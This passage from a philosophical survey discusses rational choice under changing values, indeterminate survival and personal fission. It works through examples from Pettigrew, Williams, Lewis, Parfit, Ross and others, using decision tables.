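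The paper replies that a stage's desires are enough to give it some reason to look after its immediate successor, because any stage capable of acting has desires that only that successor can satisfy. Suppose a tired stage wants to sit down. By the time anyone sits, the next stage has taken over, so the tired stage has a reason to want the next stage to be able to sit. Even a pianist who cares only about a concert three years away must want somebody to stay alive and practise in the meantime.

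The paper appeals to anticipation to extend a stage's concern to more distant stages. A stage that expects to sit down, and then learns that whoever sits down will spill hot coffee on their leg, will expect to be burned. With full information, a stage would anticipate everything its successor will experience, including the successor's own anticipations. Nobody wants to expect to dread something, so each stage has a reason to care about the stage after next, and the same reasoning extends through every later stage to Jeremy at 89.

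According to the paper, an opponent can resist several of these steps, and desires alone probably can't support a stronger axiom that requires a stage to promote every aspect of its successors' wellbeing. For example, wanting someone to be able to sit down is a reason to keep their legs healthy, but not obviously a reason to save for their pension.

A chain of reasons can also become very weak. Suppose each year's Jeremy gives the next year's concerns 0.9 as much weight as his own, and cares about later years only through this chain. At 13, he would give the concerns of the man of 89, 76 steps later, a weight of about 0.0003. The axiom of prudence would be true of this boy, but he would still have almost no reason to give up a dollar for his old age.

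Some philosophers reverse the order of explanation and hold that concern helps to determine which stages belong to one person. On the simplest version, if the boy does not care about the old man, they are two different people and the boy has neglected nobody. That makes the axiom true, but it also lets people escape imprudence by being indifferent enough. Hummel (2018) instead separates concern from identity in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, arguing that we care about later selves because of relations other than identity, and that the question of who will be us can be left to metaphysics.

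### When values change

So far, Clara and her later self have agreed that money is good, but a later self often wants something different. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a man who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. As he finishes it, he falls fatally ill and sincerely stops caring about fame. Should he send the manuscript to a publisher?

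Bricker's answer depends on whether the man's earlier desire was conditional on his continuing to have it. Someone who orders dessert at the start of a meal usually wants it only if they will still want it when it comes, so nothing is lost if they change their mind. As a young writer, the man would probably have refused to leave his life's work to the whims of a later self. In that case his past and present preferences conflict, and a prudent choice must take account of both.

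Bricker combines the utilities that a person assigns to a possible life at each time in it by taking their average. He prefers the average to the sum because of a case in which a man with incurable cancer must choose between a final year of decline and an earlier death. Bricker supposes that the longer life lasts 51 years and the shorter one 50, and that the man always values the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The sum favours the longer life, by 51 × 100 = 5,100 to 50 × 101 = 5,050, even though the man never prefers it, while the average favours the shorter one.

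It also matters whose values we use to judge each life. Bricker imagines a pill that would make someone a miserable slave but also make them prefer whatever actually happens to them. Suppose that after taking it they would value their life at −10 and the free life they gave up at −20, whereas without it they would value their free life at 50. By the slave's standards, taking the pill was the better choice. Bricker avoids this conclusion by having each possible self value the life they would actually lead, and then comparing −10 with 50. This requires comparing the utilities of counterparts in different possible worlds, as well as those of one person at different times.

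Bricker describes what prudence would recommend to someone who knew all the relevant facts, including how their values would change. He does not claim that it is rational to be prudent in this sense.

### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices nobody can have this knowledge in advance. People tend to love or hate durian, and someone who has never eaten the fruit cannot know what it tastes like. Paul thinks becoming a parent is similar, but with far more at stake. If the value of being a parent depends partly on what it is like, a childless person cannot know what number to put in that cell of the table.

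Pettigrew and others reply that a decision table can represent uncertainty about one's own utilities in the same way as uncertainty about the weather. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12, on a scale where remaining childless is worth 0. Someone with no better evidence could calculate

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

and decide against having a child. Paul objects that a person who chooses like this hands over a deeply personal decision to statistics about strangers. Her own suggestion is to choose according to how much one values discovering what the new life is like. Pettigrew finds this arbitrary, because the value of discovery is only one of many things that make parenthood good or bad. He also denies that using statistics is inauthentic, since they are evidence about what the chooser will value. This seems right if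 the figures come from people sufficiently like the chooser, which may be difficult to establish.

Paul's problem does not depend on identity, because a parent may have to make a similar choice for a child. Hummel argues that rational transformative choice does not require the person who decides to be the one transformed.

### Averaging over selves

If the chooser can at least estimate how present and later selves will value each option, Pettigrew proposes that she should maximise a weighted average. With weights α₁ to αₙ that add up to 1, the value of an option a whose outcome is certain is

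V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If the outcome is uncertain, she calculates this average for each state and weights the results by her present probabilities. Pettigrew does not average the probabilities of different selves. Beliefs aim at the truth, so her present evidence is her best guide, but no similar common aim settles a disagreement about values.

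Suppose Nora must choose between teaching and law. She expects her values to change as she grows older, whichever career she enters.

| | Present self | Later self | Average with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Average with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Law | 4 | 12 | 6.4 | 8.8 |

Nora should teach if she gives her present self a weight of 0.7 and become a lawyer if she gives it 0.4. The averages are equal when the weight is 0.625. She knows that both selves are her and what each wants, but her problem has no answer without the weights.

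Sometimes a choice changes the chooser's values. In an example from Pettigrew, Aneri is deciding between joining the police and working in conservation. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and she will value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. Suppose she gives weight α to her present self, 1 − α to her future self and none to her past selves. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

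Giving equal weight to past, present and future selves makes it possible to do well by adopting convenient values. Suppose an activist can make an unjust society somewhat better, which all three selves would value at 4. Or she can learn to love it as it is, which her past and present selves value at 2 but her future self would value at 9. Activism averages 4 and giving in averages 13/3, or about 4.3, so equal weighting favors giving in. Pettigrew finds such a conclusion intolerable and takes it as a reason to give less weight to selves whose values are far from one's present ones.

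### What sets the weights?

Pettigrew thinks that rationality sets few limits on how much weight a person gives to other selves. He recommends considering how many memories and beliefs another self shares with the present one, how similar their values are, and whether one has made sacrifices for the other. Such sacrifices can be a reason to give weight even to past selves. For example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but now prefers physics. Pettigrew argues that if her earlier selves stayed at home studying so that she would be free to choose later, she owes their wishes some weight. He considers this closer to a moral obligation than to a requirement of rationality.

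Equal weights are not a neutral alternative, because they depend on how we count selves. If Nora will hold her present values for ten more years and her later values for thirty, counting each year equally gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Teaching is then worth 4 and law 10. Counting one self for each set of values gives weights of 0.5, which makes teaching worth 6 and law 8. Pettigrew also worries that equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions, since most of the selves whose values counted might share few of their concerns.

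Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, review several rules for deciding which self has authority. Authority could always go to the present self, the earliest self, or the majority of selves. The majority rule would let 51 of a person's selves outvote the other 49, counting them all equally even though some may be children or badly informed. Giving more weight to mature and reasonable selves would still require a way to identify them. They conclude that economists should first establish what makes someone the same person over time.

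That would help determine which selves belong in the average, but not how much weight each should get, because Nora's two selves can both be Nora whether the right figure is 0.7 or 0.4. The self-interest theory does supply weights, by adding a claim about equal concern to the claim about identity.

### Comparing the scales

The averages also assume that a 12 from Nora's later self means more than a 10 from her present one, which utilities do not guarantee. In a standard method that Pettigrew describes, we choose any two numbers for a person's worst and best outcomes, then find the number for any outcome in between by asking which gamble between the two they would consider equally good. Different starting numbers represent the same preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. We therefore have to put both selves' utilities on one scale before averaging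 them.

One proposal is to assign each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that if someone imagined ever more horrible outcomes, their utility for a lemon ice cream would rise, even though they liked it no better than before.

Another proposal is to look for outcomes whose value has not changed. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as before. But a complete outcome includes her career as well as her dessert, and she now values every outcome with police work more highly. At most, the difference in value that chocolate makes has stayed the same, which fixes the size of a unit of utility but not the zero point. The unit is enough for Nora, because adding a constant to all her later self's utilities would raise both careers equally. Aneri also needs the zero points, because each career leads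 to a different later self, and moving one self's zero point could change which career ranks higher.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. For example, Aneri might judge that she values a particular life in the police more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between that life and another. Two suitable comparisons like this fix both the unit and the zero point. They are easier to make after the change, but Aneri has to choose before it, when, as Paul would point out, she may be unable to imagine her later outlook.

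Nora can still work out how precise she needs to be. Suppose one unit on her later self's scale is worth s units on her present scale. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, law is better if s is above 0.4, but the threshold rises to 1.4 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If she is confident that s is above 1.4, or confident that it is below 0.4, she can choose without deciding between the two sets of weights.

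## Choosing when survival is indeterminate

Some people may face a future in which there is no fact about whether they survive. They are then not missing any fact about their survival, and it is unclear what a probability of survival would measure. Their situation differs from that of Nora, who knew that her later self would be her, and that of Clara, who did not know whether the duplicate on Mars would be her but could give it a probability.

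### The Cabinet

Robert Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) takes its central example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A pinprick does not end a person's life, but a bomb that blows the person to bits does, even if God puts the bits back together at once. Disruptions of every severity lie between these extremes, and it seems likely that for some of them it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the person survived. Van Inwagen imagines a machine called the Cabinet with its dials set to produce such a disruption. A man called Alpha goes in and a person called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person.

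Van Inwagen lets each philosopher decide what the dials do. If survival requires keeping "enough" of one's memories and plans, the Cabinet might erase about half of them. But some views leave no room for indeterminate survival. Someone who believes in Butler's further fact can say that Alpha either survives or does not, whatever the machine does to him. An *epistemicist*, who holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, can say the same. On either view, Alpha simply does not know whether he will survive, and he can use probabilities as Clara did.

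### The broker's offer

Before Alpha enters the Cabinet, a broker makes him an offer. If he pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, now or later, and would otherwise spend the $100 on a last party. Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100, any further years as +100, riches as +100 and the party as +10. If Alpha invests and is Omega, his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The other cells follow in the same way:

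| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that Alpha is about to enter a different machine, which has a 50% chance of leaving him unharmed and a 50% chance of destroying him and building somebody else. Investing is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and rejecting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest. Investing is better whenever his probability of surviving is above 0.1.

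The Cabinet case has the same table but no such probability to enter. Alpha may know where every particle of Omega's body will be and which memories will remain, and so have nothing left to find out. He could enter 0.5 on the grounds that his case lies halfway between survival and death, but he would then need an argument for treating a borderline case like a coin toss.

### Four patterns of choice

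To see what advice Alpha could follow, Williams imagines repeating the offer many times, either to duplicates of Alpha or to Alpha himself after wiping his memory of the previous offer. The broker also varies Omega's prize. Four patterns stand out:

- *Always accept*: Alpha invests, however small the prize.
- *Always reject*: Alpha keeps his money, however large the prize.
- *Threshold*: Alpha invests if the prize is above a certain size and otherwise rejects.
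- *Inconstant*: Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes rejects, even when the prize stays the same.

In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, an earlier version of the same paper, Williams (2013) argues for the inconstant pattern by elimination, starting from two premises. The first is that identity is what matters in survival, so Alpha should count Omega's gains if and only if Omega is Alpha. The second is that indeterminacy gives us no reason to revise classical logic and semantics, in which every statement is either true or false.

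The first premise is meant to rule out both constant patterns. If Alpha should always reject, Omega's gains do not count for him, so Omega is not Alpha. If he should always accept, they do count, so Omega is Alpha. Either way, a case that was supposed to be indeterminate has a definite answer.

A threshold would make sense if Alpha had a partial stake in Omega's future, since a large prize could then make up for a small stake. Williams argues that the best way to reconcile a partial stake with the first premise is to let "Alpha is Omega" be true to some degree. The second premise rules that out, which leaves only the inconstant pattern.

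The argument against the constant patterns shows only that no correct rule can definitely require Alpha to reject every offer. If it is indeterminate whether Omega's gains count for Alpha, it may also be indeterminate whether he makes a mistake by always rejecting, and he might then be free to do so. The published version is more cautious. It sketches a similar argument, but its stated aim is to build a theory on which inconstant choice would be rational, not to show that this is the right response.

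### Caprice and Randomize

On this theory, a vague statement can be made precise in several equally good ways, called *sharpenings*. Suppose Omega keeps half of Alpha's memories and plans. A sharpening that requires 40% for survival makes "Alpha is Omega" true, and one that requires 60% makes it false. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. "Either Alpha is Omega or he is not" is determinately true, although neither alternative is determinately true.

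Each sharpening tells Alpha exactly what to believe. On some he should be certain that he is Omega, and on the others he should be certain that he is not. Williams represents Alpha's state of mind by the whole set of these opinions, without averaging them into a single credence of 0.5. Two rules then connect this state of mind to action:

- *Caprice*, a rule that Williams takes from Brian Weatherson, permits an act if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening.
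- *Randomize* tells the agent to choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the proportion of sharpenings that recommend it.

Caprice permits Alpha either to invest or to reject. It also permits him to follow the same sharpening every time, or to follow a survival sharpening only when the prize is large, so it allows all four patterns. Williams adds Randomize to exclude the first three. If 70% of sharpenings recommend investing, Alpha should invest with 70% probability.

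Randomize has a consequence that is hard to accept. Once the prize is worth more to Alpha than the party, making the prize larger has no effect on his choice. Suppose he is Omega on 95% of sharpenings and the prize is an enormous fortune. Under Randomize, he should still have a 5% chance of turning it down for the party.

Both rules also forbid compromise. Williams describes a patient on the borderline between life and death, whose doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Treating a dead patient wastes money that could have helped others. The following figures fit the story:

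| | The patient is alive | The patient is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent treatment | 10 | −10 |
| Mediocre treatment | 8 | −2 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor merely doesn't know whether the patient is alive and thinks it 50% likely, the mediocre treatment is best, with an expected utility of 3 against 0 for each of the others. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, the mediocre treatment is not best on any sharpening, so the doctor must not give it.

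### Selling the investment back

Choosing one act at a time in this way can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose that after Alpha invests, the broker offers to return half of Alpha's money if he cancels Omega's prize. The refund would pay for a modest party worth 5.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the investment | +5 | −95 |
| Keep the investment | +100 | −100 |

Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice permits it. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with +5 or −95. Rejecting the first offer would have given him +10 or −90, which is 5 better on every sharpening. If Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings and he chooses at random each time, he will invest and then cancel in a quarter of cases.

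Williams's solution is to keep a score of the sharpenings still in play. Whenever Alpha acts, he removes those on which the act was forbidden. By investing, he removes all the sharpenings on which he is not Omega. On the rest, he should keep the investment.

The same mechanism plausibly explains how people classify a series of colours that runs gradually from red to orange. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches and 100 places to draw the line. Someone who has called the first 90 patches red has ruled out 90 of these places, and 9 of the remaining 10 would make the next patch red too. The model therefore predicts strong pressure to keep saying "red". But people who finally switch often take back their last few answers too, and Williams admits it is not obvious how the model could explain this.

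### Elga's objection

Sequences of choices also cause trouble for people whose probabilities are imprecise for other reasons. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that his assumptions about such series are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

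Elga devised a further case to test Williams's theory. Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a few extra dollars, worth 1, and make the same choice in five minutes. Delaying looks obviously right, because it pays him something and leaves both options open.

But Alpha knows that he will choose at random when the time comes. If he is equally likely to choose each act, delaying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56 if he is Omega, and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he is not.

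| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Delay, then choose at random | +56 | −94 |
| Delay, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Delay, then reject | +11 | −89 |

Delaying and then choosing at random is not best in either column, so the theory forbids Alpha to delay. But the best complete plan in each column begins with a delay, so the theory forbids the first step of every plan it recommends.

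Williams agrees that Alpha should delay and considers two ways to secure this result. One is *incremental hyperplanning*. A hyperplan specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, and each sharpening recommends one. No human being could adopt a complete hyperplan, but Alpha need only ensure that each act fits a hyperplan recommended by a sharpening not yet ruled out. All of these hyperplans begin with a delay, so he should delay.

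The drawback of this solution is that it conflicts with how we normally explain a choice, which is by what the person wants and expects at the time. Alpha expects to choose at random in five minutes, but the solution requires him to ignore that expectation. Hedden could not accept this, because he holds that people must predict their own later acts as they would predict anyone else's.

The other solution, *mind-making*, keeps the ordinary calculation but changes what Alpha expects. Williams suggests that if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate what Alpha ought to believe and do. Alpha is certain that he will act rationally. On a survival sharpening, it will be rational to invest in five minutes, so he is certain that he will invest, and delaying is worth 101. On the other sharpenings, he is certain that he will reject, and delaying is worth −89. Delaying has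 the highest value in both columns.

When Alpha finally invests, he concludes that investing was rational and therefore that he will be Omega. Williams finds this solution attractive but does not want the theory to depend on it. The solution requires Alpha to be certain, on each sharpening, how he will choose, even though he knows the choice is random. It also lets him treat his arbitrary choice as a reason to believe that he will survive, although the choice has no effect on what the Cabinet does.

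Neither solution permits Alpha to let a fair coin decide for him now, even if he receives the same few dollars for doing so. He has no later choice to plan or predict, so the values remain 56 and −94, and flipping the coin is forbidden. Yet flipping it would give him the same chances of investing and rejecting as delaying and then choosing at random. Williams accepts this result. He points out that someone who flips a coin has not taken a side, so no sharpening is eliminated, and nothing then prevents him from selling the investment back at a loss.

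### Survival by degrees

On Parfit's view, Alpha can set identity aside and count Omega's good in proportion to how strongly the two are psychologically connected. *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014) works this out for a connectedness of 0.7. The years after the Cabinet are worth 200 with riches and 100 without, so Alpha should invest, because investing is worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40 and rejecting is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20. At this level of connectedness, he should invest whenever riches would add more than 10/0.7, or about 14.3, to the value of those years.

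David Lewis tried to reach similar results without giving up the idea that identity matters. On his account, two stages belong to one person only if they are connected strongly enough, and it is vague how strong is enough. Each sharpening sets a different minimum. If the minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a connectedness of 0.7 exceeds 70% of them, and "Alpha is Omega" is true to degree 0.7. (With an uneven spread, the two numbers would not match.)

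Williams points out that this does not yet tell Alpha what to do, because Randomize could use the same 70% as his chance of investing. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who uses degrees with the same structure, denies that they affect desire in the way Lewis needs. In her example, someone who wants an apple considers a fruit that is half apple and half pear. She says that how much they would like to eat this fruit has no bearing on how desirable it is to eat an apple.

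To get Parfit's figures, Alpha has to treat the degree of truth as a probability. Let C be his credence that he is Omega. If identity is what matters, investing is worth −100 + 200C. This equals Parfit's −100 + 200 × 0.7 only if C = 0.7. So Alpha must be exactly 70% confident that he is Omega, even though he knows every relevant fact. An all-knowing being would have to be 70% confident too. But if every statement were either true or false, such a being would be certain of each truth and reject each falsehood. Lewis's approach therefore conflicts with the second premise of the argument for inconstant choice. It keeps logical truths such as "Either Alpha is Omega or he is not", but gives up the assumption that there are only two truth values.

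### No answer, two answers or one

Expected utility theory alone gives Alpha no answer, because he has no probability to put in the table. His problem is underspecified: the best act depends on whether Omega's payoffs are his own, and that is left open. But nobody can fix this by supplying a missing detail, as they could if the broker had forgotten to say who would be paid. Alpha needs either a further rule for choosing or a different aim.

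If he still cares about identity, and every statement is either true or false, the most defensible view is that he may choose either option. Caprice is enough to support this view. Randomize also requires him to choose arbitrarily. The main reason for adding that requirement was to produce the inconstant pattern, but the argument by elimination did not show that this pattern is the only rational one.

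However, the permission is weak. On the mind-making view, Williams compares it to decriminalisation, which spares people punishment for an act whether or not the act is legal. Anyone who called Alpha irrational for investing would be relying on one sharpening as arbitrarily as Alpha relied on another. This protects Alpha from criticism but doesn't give him a reason to prefer either act.

If Alpha cares about connectedness instead of identity, the broker's original offer almost always has one right answer. He should invest if connectedness is above 0.1 and reject the offer if it is below. On Lewis's account of degrees, Alpha should choose the same way and can still say that he cares about himself, but only if he accepts that truth comes in degrees. Williams is agnostic about whether concern should follow connectedness. When the prize is a fortune and survival is nearly complete, it is much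 easier to believe that Alpha should invest than that he may choose the party.

Alpha can decide on some offers without settling any of this. If the broker charged nothing for the investment and paid him a dollar to sign, signing would be better on every sharpening.

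## Choosing when there will be several successors or copies

The Cabinet left Alpha with one successor, who was neither clearly him nor clearly somebody else. The double teletransporter leaves Pre with two, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Each continues her mental life as fully as ordinary survival would. She has to work out how to compare them when one will do well and the other badly.

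### Neither, each, or two people all along

The standard version of this case, called *fission*, involves dividing a brain. Suppose surgeons move half of a woman's brain into a new head and destroy the other half. On a psychological theory, she is the person who wakes up. If they instead move each half into a different head, each person who wakes up has as good a claim to be her as the single survivor had. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* explains why she cannot be both. The two wake up in separate beds, and tickling one makes only that one laugh, so they are different people. If she were identical to each of them, they would be identical to each other.

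Parfit concludes that she is neither successor but keeps everything that matters in survival. Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes, *What Matters in Survival*, add that she can still say she survives as each of them if "survive" no longer implies identity.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, presents Parfit's argument in terms of a choice. Suppose someone will torture whoever wakes up after a patient's brain surgery. If the surgeons transplant only one half of her brain, she will survive and suffer. If they transplant both halves, then on Parfit's account of identity she will cease to exist and two new people will suffer. It would be absurd for her to request the double operation to escape the torture. So her fear cannot just be that someone identical to her will be in pain.

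Lewis, by contrast, takes a person to be a whole whose stages all stand in relation R to one another, with no larger whole meeting the same condition. The stages before the operation belong to two such wholes, one for each later life. On this view, two people shared every stage until the operation separated them, so nobody ceases to exist and the double operation is not a way to escape torture.

On Sider's stage view, both successors are Pre's temporal counterparts, so "I will wake up in Los Angeles" and "I will wake up in San Francisco" are both true when she says them. Still, nobody will wake up in both cities at once.

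### Three options and four rankings

Suppose Pre can set the machine in three ways. Each number measures how good the rest of a successor's life will be for that successor.

- *Option A*: Lefty gets 100 and Righty gets −60.
- *Option B*: Lefty and Righty get 10 each.
- *Option C*: the machine makes only one successor, who gets 15.

If Pre wants good things only for someone identical to her, and neither of her two successors would be identical to her, then A and B are worth 0 to her and C is worth 15. The torture case makes this way of choosing look mistaken. If she instead cares about all her successors, she needs a rule for combining their interests.

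| Rule | Option A | Option B | Option C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the successors' results | 40 | 20 | 15 | A, B, C |
| Average them | 20 | 10 | 15 | A, C, B |
| Look only at the worst-off successor | −60 | 10 | 15 | C, B, A |
| Weight Lefty 0.45 and Righty 0.55 | 12 | 10 | 15 | C, A, B |

In the last row, a single successor has a weight of 1. The four rules produce four different rankings, although they are applied to the same facts about how many successors there will be and how each will fare. None of the accounts of identity determines which rule to use. On Lewis's view, two people are involved in A and B, and on the stage view, Pre will have both results, but neither view determines how much good for Lefty would make up for Righty's misery.

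Adding up what each successor gets favors options with more successors. A machine that made ten people with 5 each would total 50, against 40 for option A. Whether extra people should count in this way is a familiar dispute in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses fission to challenge theories that try to avoid the dispute. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, grants that wanting as many successors as possible does not seem unreasonable at first. He objects that in a world that branches constantly, nobody could keep track of how many successors each act would produce. The paper is unpublished, and he no longer vouches for its contents. His objection does not apply to Pre, who divides only once, into two people.

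*Ethics in Many Worlds*, an essay on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, suggests that each copy's interests might count in inverse proportion to the number of copies, which is close to averaging. Averaging ignores how many copies there are, but it can reward getting rid of people. If the machine painlessly destroyed Righty in option A before he could suffer, the average for the survivors would rise from 20 to 100. Wallace discusses a similar bet called quantum roulette, in which a selfish gambler collects a fortune in a few branches of reality and dies painlessly in all the others. The gambler seems to have nothing to lose, since every surviving successor is rich, but Wallace is sceptical of this reasoning.

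If Righty were already worse off than Lefty, the worst-off rule would require Pre to give up a fortune that would go to Lefty in order to spare Righty a slightly worse headache. Unequal weights avoid such extremes but need a justification. Pre might care more about Righty, as Parfit would permit, if the machine copied more of her memories into him. With these figures, a small difference in weights could change how A and C rank, because A beats C only if Lefty's weight is above 75/160, or about 0.47.

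Wallace argues that an agent should give successors equal weight when nothing distinguishes them. In his example, an agent is about to branch into two people, one in a world where a particle decays and one in a world where it does not. The agent can send $1,000 to either successor, and the payment process then erases every trace of the decay and of the agent's choice. Either choice therefore leads to the same result, one person with $1,000 and one without. An agent who cares only about how the money is later spent should be indifferent between the two choices, which means giving each successor a weight of 0.5. The erasure itself makes no difference to either successor, so the agent should be indifferent without it too.

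The argument assumes that the agent does not care which route led to which successor. This assumption is reasonable if the successors are two exact duplicates, though an agent who cares about keeping her original atoms could reject it if only one successor has them.

Even with agreed weights, the value of a set of successors may not be a weighted sum. Wallace reports an example from Adam Elga, in which someone would rather be a physicist than a musician but would most like to have a successor in each career, even though making both physicists would be better for each taken separately. Wallace compares this person to someone who would give the last square of chocolate to Alice if they had to choose, but would rather toss a coin between Alice and Bob. That preference is no longer puzzling once we include the fairness of the coin toss in the description of the outcome. Similarly, Pre could count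 "having a musician as my other successor" as part of what makes a successor's life valuable to her, but she could not then work out the value of each successor's life without knowing about the other.

### Ross's tortured chooser

When all the prospects are bad, averaging can also favour adding a successor who suffers. Suppose that without division one successor would suffer ten years of torture, and that with division one would suffer ten years and another nine. Division lowers the average to 9.5 years, so the averaging rule favours it, although the first successor suffers just as much and the second suffers too.

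Jacob Ross argues in *Divided we fall* (2014) that ordinary self-interest leads to a similar result whatever theory of identity is true. As Noonan reports the argument, a man called Clive has been tortured all his life. He can have an operation that preserves one half of his brain and replaces the other, leaving one survivor who will suffer for ten more years. Or he can divide into Lefty, who will suffer for ten years, and Righty, who will suffer for nine. Clive plainly has no important reason to divide.

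Ross then introduces a coin toss. If Clive has the operation with one survivor, the toss determines only which half of his brain the surgeons preserve. If he divides, it determines which successor suffers for ten years and which for nine. Ross argues that, on Lewis's view, anyone who might be Clive after a decision to divide has an even chance of suffering for nine or ten years, an expected 9.5 years. The lone survivor would certainly suffer for ten. Self-interest would then give Clive a reason to divide, even though the coin toss has not made division any better.

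Noonan replies that nobody has an expectation of 9.5 years of suffering. If Clive is going to divide, two people are already present, and neither can single himself out with the thought "I". Each can think only that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, and both are certain of that. They do not know whether the person with the left half will suffer longer, but neither can wonder whether he is that person.

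The reply protects Lewis's view from Ross, but it also weakens self-interest before fission. If neither of the people sharing Pre's body can think of a future as *his* or *hers* in particular, neither has a selfish reason to prefer A to B or B to A. Noonan also accepts that a lone survivor can refer to himself as "I" before the operation, but that the survivor does not know he can, because for all he knows he will divide. This has the awkward result that whether Clive is one selfish chooser or two depends on what he is about to choose.

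Ross also argues from how things look after the fission. Suppose Lefty suffers nine years of torture and Righty ten, but without fission there would have been one survivor, with the right half of the brain, who suffered ten. Ross holds that Lefty has no important selfish reason to prefer the fission, since it only added nine years of torture to the world. Noonan answers that God could reasonably see it that way, but that Lefty, once separated, can think "I would have suffered ten years", because the lone survivor is his counterpart, and nine years are better for him than ten.

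This seems right about Lefty, but his later preference, like Nighttime Mitty's, gives no guidance to anyone choosing beforehand.

### A hundred people eating one pie

Lewis's view causes a different problem for someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everybody. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan imagine six people sharing a cherry pie cut into six slices. A person's first slice gives them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so eating the whole pie is worth 63. Giving each person one slice therefore seems best.

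Then one of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right, a hundred people already share her body, and all of them enjoy whatever she eats. If she got the whole pie, the other five would lose 160 units, but the hundred people would gain 100 × 31 = 3,100. Maximizing the average also favors giving her the pie, because the average for all 105 people would rise from 32 to 60. This is so even though she will have digested and forgotten the pie before she divides. Briggs and Nolan compare her to Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, an imaginary being that gets so much more out of resources than the rest of us that it seems entitled to all of them.

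They also describe a dying patient who has had a long, happy life and has a week left. A machine can divide her, but both successors will be in pain until they die. Suppose the pain reduces the value of each whole life from 100 to 60. On Lewis's view, both successors have lived the happy years, so division raises the total from 100 to 120. A hospital committee trying to maximize the total would have to require the procedure, and then repeat it on the successors if the figures allowed. Yet each successor would have been better off without any division.

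Lewis's definition can imply that there are many people even when no machine has copied anyone. He imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose memories and character change completely every 137 years. Each stretch of 137 years is then a separate person, and if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of them are present at his 300th birthday. Briggs and Nolan ask whether to bring a cake that will give him indigestion the next morning. Some of the people present will die overnight and get only the cake, while others will come into existence overnight and get only the indigestion.

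On Lewis's account, we say that six people are sharing the pie because, when we count people at a particular time, we count those who share a stage as one. Briggs and Nolan doubt that this will help, because a moral theory has to compare whole histories, not just moments. They find it more promising to add up the welfare of stages instead of persons. The future hundred then count as one while they eat the pie, and the patient's happy years count once.

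Critics can object that this makes a life that improves from misery to contentment no better than the same life in reverse. Briggs and Nolan suggest that how well a stage is doing might depend partly on the stages around it. If Pre counts stages, an enjoyable lunch before the scan counts once, as it should. She still has to decide how to combine what happens to Lefty and Righty afterwards.

### Betting before the split

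One way to decide is to treat fission like a gamble. In *Sider's stage theory and expectancy prior to personal fission*, Tappenden (2008) imagines a chooser, Stagio, whom a machine will divide while he is unconscious. His successors will wake up in a green room and a blue room, each with a bank account as large as Stagio's. For a stake of 1, the successor in the green room will receive 3 and the one in the blue room nothing.

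Suppose first that the successors wake up in the dark and can still bet. Each thinks his room is equally likely to be green or blue, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and both should take it. If Stagio had to place the bet before the split, he would know that both successors would soon wish he had. Tappenden concludes that he should pay.

Tappenden then considers the same case with the lights on, where the successor in the blue room will see at once that he has lost. But this successor can still recognise that he would have accepted the bet in the dark, and Tappenden argues that it is unreasonable to regret a good bet just because one lost it. So Stagio should bet as he would on the toss of a fair coin, although he is certain both that he will win and that he will lose. In a later version, *Expectancy and rational action prior to personal fission* (2010), Tappenden adds that the conclusion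 holds "with some qualification".

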